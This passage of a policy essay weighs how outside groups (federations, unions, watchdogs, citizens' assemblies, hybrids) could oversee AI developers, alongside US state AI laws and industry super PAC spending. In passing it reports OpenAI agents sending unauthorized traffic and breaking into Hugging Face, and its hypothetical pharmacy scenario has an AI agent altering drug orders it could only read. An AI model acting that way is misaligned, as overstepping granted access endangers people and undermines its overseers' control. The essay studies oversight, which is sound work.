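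Incident reports go to a state office. California exempts them from its public records law, and the public gets only anonymized summaries. This may be acceptable, since a report on a security failure could help the next attacker, and Bovens's forum can be an agency acting for the public. But outsiders have to trust the agency to ask good questions.

Reporting deadlines also work poorly when a company doesn't understand what has happened. A 72-hour deadline would have helped little during the two months in 2026 when OpenAI hadn't grasped what its agents' unauthorized traffic meant. SB 53's whistleblower protections may help when an employee sees a problem and the managers disagree.

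An outside auditor might have looked at those logs sooner, so the Illinois law adds the most to what California and New York already require. Its value will depend on who chooses the auditors, what they are allowed to see and how much they can publish. If developers can choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do with financial auditors, a harsh auditor risks losing the client.

The fines are the weakest part. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, and a $1 million fine is less than a thousandth of one percent of that. A company with that much money would worry more about bad publicity, or about how a finding might affect a private lawsuit.

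### Who produced the state laws

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut down a dangerous model. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies had publicly supported it, as had many actors. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for recommendations. Wiener based much of a new bill, SB 53, on their report and left out the audits and the shutdown requirement. Encode, an advocacy group founded by a high school student, was one of the organizations that sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it.

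New York's law was also weakened before it was final. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who used to work in the technology industry, wrote it with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After heavy industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers reduce the fines and bring the text closer to California's, and the prohibition was removed.

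Legislators, a few academics and small expert groups therefore decided most of what these laws contain. If mass campaigns had shaped the laws, we would expect more in them about jobs, children or a pause, which are what protesters and most voters talk about. Public concern probably made it safer for legislators to vote for the bills, and later for Illinois to restore the audits that California had dropped. OpenAI's researchers, some of whom pressed the company to support state regulation, may also have helped in Illinois.

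### Super PACs and the defeat of Alex Bores

The industry has tried to make such votes riskier for politicians. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with $100 million to support politicians friendly to AI (Fortune, 2025). By April 2026 it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A smaller rival, Public First, supports stricter regulation and received $1 million from Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

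Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analyzed campaign finance records for The Intercept and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Bores. He was running for Congress in New York's 12th district and lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June.

The $21.3 million includes spending both for and against Bores, so it isn't what the industry paid to beat him. His defeat also doesn't prove that the money decided the race. A month later, Axios judged in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that candidates weren't clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had raised the issue's profile.

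The race could still influence politicians who had no part in it. A state legislator considering an AI bill has now seen what happened to someone who wrote one. In Tufekci's terms, Leading the Future gave a costly signal of its capacity to hurt a candidate, and the tens of millions it had not spent made the threat believable elsewhere.

Voters may not have known that AI was at stake. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Leading the Future's Republican affiliate spent about $372,000 on a Texas ad that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. The group's Democratic affiliate ran a Utah ad praising Ben McAdams for having fought MAGA, according to Koltai (2026) in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*.

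By the general election, the industry had become more cautious. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates in both parties hurrying to distance themselves from data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and its network had last reported $34 million in cash. By then, Greg Brockman had also withheld the second half of his pledge.

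Observers told The Intercept that the networks had realized how unpopular AI was. The timing fits that explanation, but backing a near-certain winner is also a sensible way to gain an ally in Congress.

The public can't easily check how the money was spent. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog group complained in May that this hid who was really being paid. The Federal Election Commission didn't have enough members in office to act on the complaint.

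### Attempts to override the states

The dispute over who may regulate AI continued after the 99 to 1 vote. In late 2025 Republican leaders in the House tried and failed to put a new moratorium into the annual defense bill. President Trump then signed an executive order in December. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome.

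An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do it. The order also called for a draft federal law that would override state laws, except those on child safety and most of those on data centers. The White House published its recommendations to Congress in March 2026.

The state laws remained in place in late 2026. California was enforcing SB 53, and New York had opened registration for the developers that its law will cover from January 1. A federal override would affect Illinois most, because Congress could cancel the state's audits before the first one begins in 2028.

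## Organizational forms that could sustain oversight

Even a good reporting law needs people outside the company who will read the reports, notice what is missing and object to a bad answer, and who will still be doing so in five years. Several kinds of organization already do part of that work. Roughly rated on the four tests of oversight, they have different gaps:

| Form | Access to information | Ability to judge | Power to impose a cost | Persistence |
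| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership federation | Weak | Weak unless it hires experts | Votes and local pressure | Strong if volunteers stay |
| Union | Strong in the workplaces it covers | Strong on its members' own work | Arbitration and strikes | Strong, but terms reopen only every few years |
| Watchdog or litigation group | Records requests, leaks and court orders | Strong | Strong where a law applies | Strong while donors pay |
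| Citizens' assembly | What organizers and witnesses supply | Strong after weeks of study | None of its own | Weak, since most assemblies dissolve |
| Hybrid | Through insiders and regulators | Through its experts | Through members and regulators | As strong as its standing body |

### Membership federations

A membership federation is a national body made up of local groups that recruit members and train leaders. Hahrie Han, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, studied why some local groups keep people involved and others don't. For *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), she compared chapters of American health and environmental associations that had strong records of participation with chapters that had weak ones.

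In some weaker chapters, a few knowledgeable volunteers did nearly everything themselves. Others relied on mobilizing, which means getting many people to take one action. The most active chapters combined mobilizing with organizing, which means developing people who recruit, lead and stay. They used a petition or an event to find people who might do more, made them responsible for work they had to do together, and coached them.

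In 2016, Han also published three field experiments with two national associations. People were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when an association tried to build a relationship with them instead of just asking for a favor. This is good evidence about how to get people to participate, but it doesn't show that a campaign's target concedes, since an active chapter can still lose.

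Humans in Control, an American group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, is trying to organize people around AI. Its paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as director in August. The group is concentrating on states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, where volunteers can question candidates who haven't settled their positions. By August, it had begun forming teams and giving presentations, but considered it too early to tell whether volunteers would stay and build teams that could run without close direction from staff.

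In this model, whether a group grows or shrinks depends heavily on retention. Suppose a group starts with 20 volunteer leaders, and every six months half of them each train one new leader. If a quarter of the existing leaders quit in each period, the group has about 49 leaders after two years. If 60 percent quit, it has about 13.

Irreplaceable, which organized the October walkout, has so far relied more on mobilizing. People join by signing up for text messages on its website, where the group promises them "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". The group plans to bring workers, parents, nurses and faith leaders together with labor and consumer organizations in 2027. Those organizations already have members who know one another, so the coalition could grow much faster than a network of new chapters.

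A federation's threat to cost politicians votes works only if they believe it has the votes. In October 2026, Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to AI safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Anyone can send such a warning, so its effect depends on what candidates know about the group's supporters in their districts. A federation's greater weakness is that having thousands of members doesn't entitle it to see a developer's files.

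### Unions

A union can get information from an employer by making disclosure part of a contract. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) did this in 2023 after a 148-day strike (Carpenter, *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers' new WGA contract*). Fortune's *Generative AI Hollywood screenwriters deal hints at future labor battles* (2023) reported that the studios had wanted to leave AI until the 2026 negotiations. The strike, which was also about pay and staffing, got writers AI rules three years earlier.

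According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the contract provides that:

- AI is not a writer, so a studio can't give someone an AI-written script and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite.
- A studio can't require a writer to use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent.
- A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.
- Each company must discuss its use of AI with the Guild, at least twice a year if the Guild asks.

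The Guild also set up an AI committee that collects reports from members. It had met separately with every major studio and had seen no evidence that they were using AI to write scripts, according to a 2025 article in the Guild's magazine, Written By. The studios may have been obeying the contract, or the Guild may have missed violations. Writers have a strong reason to report an AI draft that would cut their pay, but some may not recognize one.

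A newsroom dispute is better evidence that unions can enforce AI clauses. Journalists at Politico and E&E News accused management of breaking the AI rules in their first contract. *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI* (Roush, 2025) describes the hearing that July, and the arbitrator later ruled for the union. The journalists therefore had a right to information, people able to judge it and a third party who could rule against the company.

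The Hollywood contract didn't stop studios from training AI on scripts they owned, which was a large gap. In December 2024 the Guild urged studios to sue the technology companies that had used writers' work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Writers union demands studios stop tech companies from using AI to train* (2024). Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney the next June, but they had their own copyrights to protect, so the Guild's pressure may not have been the reason.

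The 2026 contract keeps the earlier rules and partly fills the gap. Under the text published by WGA (2026), a studio must notify the Guild if it is paid to let an unaffiliated company train a commercial, publicly available AI system on writers' scripts. The Guild can then ask to meet about the license, including any payment to writers, but it can't veto the license. The clause doesn't guarantee writers any money or require a studio to give notice when it trains its own system.

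The Guild's main aim in 2026 was to rescue its health fund. Its summary of the deal projects at least $321 million in additional contributions. Writers may well have been right to put health insurance first, but people who depend on a union to oversee AI have no say in such choices. The new contract runs until May 2030, which is a long time to wait before reopening the rules on AI. Confidentiality agreements can also limit what the Guild tells anyone about its meetings. The Guild also bargains with studios, not AI developers. A union at a frontier developer would have more relevant information, but its members might use their power to protect their own stake in the company, as the 2023 revolt at OpenAI showed.

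### Watchdog and litigation groups

Watchdog groups don't need a large membership. Their lawyers and technical experts request records, file complaints and bring lawsuits, and rely on a court or regulator to impose penalties. Lawyers have used this approach against Idaho's state government over its Medicaid formula since 2012.

Max Schrems sustained legal pressure on Facebook for years. In 2013, as an Austrian law student, he complained to Ireland's data regulator that the company was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. The European Union's highest court struck down the agreement that allowed such transfers in 2015, and its replacement in 2020. By then Schrems had founded noyb, a privacy organization with its own staff. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for such transfers.

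The case took ten years, and the EU approved a third transfer agreement within two months of the fine. But few protest movements have kept up pressure on one company for a decade, and none of the boycotts of AI companies has cost its target close to the amount of the fine.

Schrems could act because European law gave him a right to complain. Americans who sue often have to show that they have already suffered a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had labeled 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list that included terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could seek damages in federal court over that label. People who fear that an AI model might help someone attack a power grid would find it even harder to sue before an attack.

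Access is also difficult to get without a legal right to it. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, as one of two outside investigators. Redwood could understand the evidence, but OpenAI could choose whether to invite it, and an investigator that wants to be invited again has a reason to be lenient.

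Companies can also make a small watchdog's work expensive. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was funding its critics. Whatever the motive, a group with a few employees has to spend time and money on lawyers to answer a subpoena.

### Citizens' assemblies

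A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, selected by lottery to resemble the population, who study a question and recommend a decision. The best-known success is Ireland's. From late 2016 to April 2017, 99 residents and a judge spent five weekends hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners about the country's constitutional ban on abortion. In the assembly's ballot, 64 percent supported allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations, and in May 2018, 66.4 percent of voters chose to remove the ban.

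The assembly helped politicians by showing that ordinary people would accept a change many had considered too risky to propose. But activists had campaigned against the ban for decades, and Ireland can't amend its constitution without a referendum, so the assembly's recommendation had an obvious route to a binding decision. Later assemblies have been less successful. After one on gender equality, the government proposed two amendments whose wording departed from the assembly's advice, and voters rejected both by large margins in 2024.

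France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had no such route. Its 150 members produced 149 proposals in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their work on "without filter", but he rejected three proposals immediately, and his government weakened many others. Estimates of how many became policy vary widely, depending on whether they count weakened versions. In 2021, the members gave the government an average grade of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

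The members could complain, but their term was ending and they had no way to penalize Macron for breaking his promise. The German-speaking region of Belgium has tried to solve this problem with a permanent council of 24 residents. The council chooses subjects for new assemblies and follows up on their recommendations, and the regional parliament has to explain any that it rejects. This gives residents a lasting body and a right to an answer, but the region has fewer than 80,000 people and no frontier AI developer.

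Taiwan has used a faster method against online scam advertisements with faked images of celebrities, a problem partly caused by AI. In March 2024 the digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen numbers, and about 450 people spent a day discussing the problem online in small groups. They supported making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for losses. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law imposing new duties on platforms.

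Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, says the deliberation played an important part in that law. The timing is consistent with this, but fraud was already very unpopular, so the legislature might have acted anyway. The government also wanted advice and had the legal power to act on it, which is seldom the case when an outside group wants to restrain a reluctant company.

AI developers have held public-input exercises of their own. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles and later added one, about disability rights, to those it used for its Claude 3 models. The same year, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of gathering public views. In both cases the company chose the question and could decide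 how much of the public's input to adopt.

In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) cite research showing that most public participation in AI happens after developers have made the main design decisions, and that most projects inform or consult people instead of sharing control. They also think no community process can realistically overcome the barriers of money and scale to training the largest models. They see more hope for participation in systems that schools, farms or newsrooms build on top of those models. That participation would help the people who use such systems, but it wouldn't give the public a say in whether a developer trains a more dangerous model.

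### Hybrids

A hybrid combines a standing organization with a large online network that can act quickly. The best evidence for this form is still the campaign against SOPA, which combined expert groups with millions of people who contacted Congress.

Several AI groups are trying something similar. Online creators who say they have more than 300 million subscribers combined are collecting signatures for a global slowdown through Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*. The Center for AI Safety promises to deliver the signatures to lawmakers, and signers can give a postal code so that their own representative receives theirs. Matching signers to representatives improves on most petitions, but signing is still a single easy action.

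In *Memo*, Grace (2026) proposes a network called Firebell, whose members would act as a human fire alarm for AI. They might ring bells outside a laboratory when its work becomes more dangerous. To be useful for oversight, the network would need someone who could tell when the danger had increased, and the laboratory would need a reason to respond.

To see how the parts could work together, suppose the nurse with a million signatures spends two years organizing. Two percent of the signers join a federation and pay $5 a month, giving it 20,000 members and $1.2 million a year. The other 980,000 remain on an email list. The federation keeps a panel of independent experts on call. Suppose also that a state regulator can demand a developer's records and suspend a product.

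1. **Report.** A hospital pharmacist who belongs to the federation notices that an AI agent has changed drug orders it had permission only to read. She alerts the federation and the regulator.
2. **Expert assessment.** Within three days, the panel reproduces the fault on a test system and rates it 4 out of 5 for severity.
3. **Preset trigger.** The members voted a year earlier on what to do about a level 4 incident. If the developer doesn't explain it within a week, they will begin a campaign, and they will stop when the panel confirms a fix.
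4. **Member action.** The week passes without an explanation. Local groups visit legislators in 60 districts, and members who work in hospitals press their employers to stop using the agent for drug orders. The email network spreads the panel's findings.
5. **Regulator's decision.** The regulator demands the logs and suspends the feature. The panel checks the repair before members end the campaign, and again six months later.

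Each part prevents a different failure:

| Missing part | What happens without it |
| --- | --- |
| Incident report | Nobody outside the company knows that there is anything to investigate. |
| Expert assessment | The developer calls the pharmacist mistaken, and the regulator can't tell who is right. |
| Preset trigger | Members argue about what to do, as the protesters in Gezi Park did, until attention fades. |
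| Member action | The regulator has a sound complaint but leaves it behind more urgent work. |
| Regulator with legal power | The developer promises an internal review and decides for itself when the review is over. |

The trigger also solves part of the bargaining problem, since the developer knows what will end the campaign and whom to talk to. But it can be too rigid. If the developer has a good reason for needing ten days, the federation must either punish a reasonable delay or break its own rule. The federation could leave some room for judgement by letting an elected committee grant one short extension, provided it publishes its reasons.

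False alarms are a more serious danger. Suppose the federation receives 100 reports a year, five of them serious. The panel recognizes 80 percent of the serious ones but wrongly rates 10 percent of the others as serious. The federation would start about 13 or 14 campaigns a year, and only four would be justified. Members and regulators would soon start ignoring them. Requiring a second panel with the same error rates to agree would cut the total to about four campaigns, of which roughly three would be justified. But the second check would miss more real incidents, and it would help much less if both panels relied on the same misleading information from the developer.

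### The timing problem

The nurse took two years to build her federation, and Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out a longer timeline. The group intends to build its base in 2026, assemble its coalition in 2027, make AI a major election issue in 2028, and press a new president and Congress to act in the first hundred days of 2029. It wants binding federal rules by January 1, 2030. Humans in Control also aims for presidential action in early 2029.

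AI develops faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A year later it paused some training, partly because of concerns about the cyber capabilities of an upcoming model. Rules that seem adequate in a 2027 coalition agreement may not fit the models of 2030.

There is a good argument for waiting until a movement is strong. da Rui and Fournes expect a sudden event to briefly make new laws possible, and argue that a movement can use that opportunity only if it has built capacity beforehand. PauseAI UK's experience supports them, since few of the people who joined its campaign online in September 2026 marched that November.

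Da Rui and Fournes also note that governments lose leverage over a company as they build its systems into public services, because restraining the company then disrupts those services. A group that waits until 2029 to ask for the power to suspend models may find that hospitals and tax offices already depend on the ones it wants to suspend.

Which consideration matters more depends on when the important decisions will be made. Suppose each year brings a 50 percent chance of an event that opens a window for new rules. A group that spends everything on immediate campaigns has a 15 percent chance of using any window successfully. A group that concentrates on training organizers has only a 5 percent chance in its first year, but the chance rises to 15, 30 and then 45 percent. Their chances of winning rules before it is too late are:

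| Time left before the important decisions | Campaign now | Build first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two years | 14% | 10% |
| Three years | 21% | 23% |
| Four years | 27% | 41% |

With these numbers, building first is better if at least three years are left. If the time left is either two or four years, campaigning now is better only if the two-year case is at least about 75 percent likely. The result assumes that the slower group improves ninefold, which few new organizations manage.

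*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) shows how uncomfortable the choice is. Gates founded Humans in Control, which plans around the 2028 election, but thinks there is probably little time left to slow AI. Gates says that grassroots work, moving money and turning it into results all take time, and wants funding to arrive in weeks instead of months. More money could pay for staff sooner, but it can't give volunteers two years of experience working together.

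Groups don't have to choose between campaigning early and building capacity first. An early campaign can build capacity if organizers follow up with the people who come, as the Tea Party's first rallies helped create the local organizations that later won elections. But a series of small, unsuccessful protests could exhaust the volunteers a movement needs later and show politicians that they can safely ignore it.

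Early effort therefore seems best spent on goals that a weak movement can achieve and that would still be useful once it is stronger. Small expert groups have already helped pass reporting laws, which later campaigners can build on. Loosely organized crowds are better at stopping proposals than writing them, so they could help block a federal override of state laws while others organize. Groups can also save time by working with unions, congregations and professional associations whose members already trust one another, as the nuclear freeze campaign did. Only companies and governments now have the power to stop a dangerous training run, so none of this would prevent one next month.

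### Oligarchy, donors and unrepresentative members

If these organizations gain power over AI companies, they will need oversight too. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that even democratic organizations come under the control of a few leaders. His main example was Germany's Social Democratic Party, which was committed to equality. A large party can't decide everything in a mass meeting, so it delegates work to full-time officials. These officials become more skilled than the members and control the party's money and newspapers, while most members are too busy to challenge them. Since the officials' jobs depend on the party, they come to care more about its survival than its original aims.

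For an oversight group, that could mean softening a report to keep its access to a developer. Going without formal leaders doesn't solve the problem, as Freeman's work on hidden elites showed, and Gamson's successful groups tended to be more centralized. Michels called his conclusion an iron law, but there are exceptions. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union in which two permanent parties competed for office and incumbents regularly lost. Strong local branches and friendships among printers gave challengers a base that the national leaders didn't control.

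The usual safeguards are contested elections, limited terms, open accounts and local groups with their own funds, but they work only if members use them. In 2026, 4,738 of the Writers Guild's more than 11,000 members voted on the new contract, compared with about 9,000 in 2023, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract*. More than 90 percent of those who voted approved it, so many nonvoters may have been content. Limited terms also have a drawback, because replacing a technical expert every two years would benefit the developer.

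Donors may be a more immediate problem for AI groups. Stan describes a $36 million grant to Redwood Research from the foundation Coefficient Giving. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Much of the money for outside scrutiny could then come from people who become richer when AI companies do. These donors may sincerely want strict oversight, but a group that recommends halting a product would threaten their wealth.

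Humans in Control accepts gifts from employees of frontier developers but not from founders or top executives. That removes the largest conflicts of interest, though an engineer with valuable shares has some of the same interests as a founder. Members' dues are safer but raise much less money. The nurse's federation would need 30 years to collect $36 million. A legislature could instead charge developers a compulsory fee and let an independent public body distribute it, so that no company could punish a critic by withdrawing support, but that body would need protection from industry influence.

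Companies can also fund groups that look like citizens' movements. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes Build American AI, an offshoot of the industry's super PAC. The group planned to advertise in favor of federal rather than state regulation, and as a nonprofit it didn't have to name its donors. If oversight groups named their large donors and let outsiders verify their membership, officials could more easily tell them apart from such campaigns.

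Even an honest, independent group may not resemble the public. People who have free evenings and already worry about AI are more likely to join, while a night-shift worker whose employer manages her with AI may never attend. Humans in Control is looking for parents and people in small cities and rural areas, which should help, but volunteers will still differ from people who don't join. Citizens' assemblies reduce the problem by balancing their members for age, sex and region, but they don't remove it, because people can decline the invitation. In Taiwan, about one person took part for every 450 invitations sent by text message.

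A federation could combine the two methods by asking a randomly selected panel of residents to review its campaign trigger each year. If the members wanted to campaign over every level 3 incident and the panel preferred to wait for level 4, the leaders would learn that their supporters were more alarmed than other people. The leaders could still ignore the panel, as Macron ignored parts of the climate convention's advice, unless the federation's rules required them to publish its verdict and put it to a members' vote.
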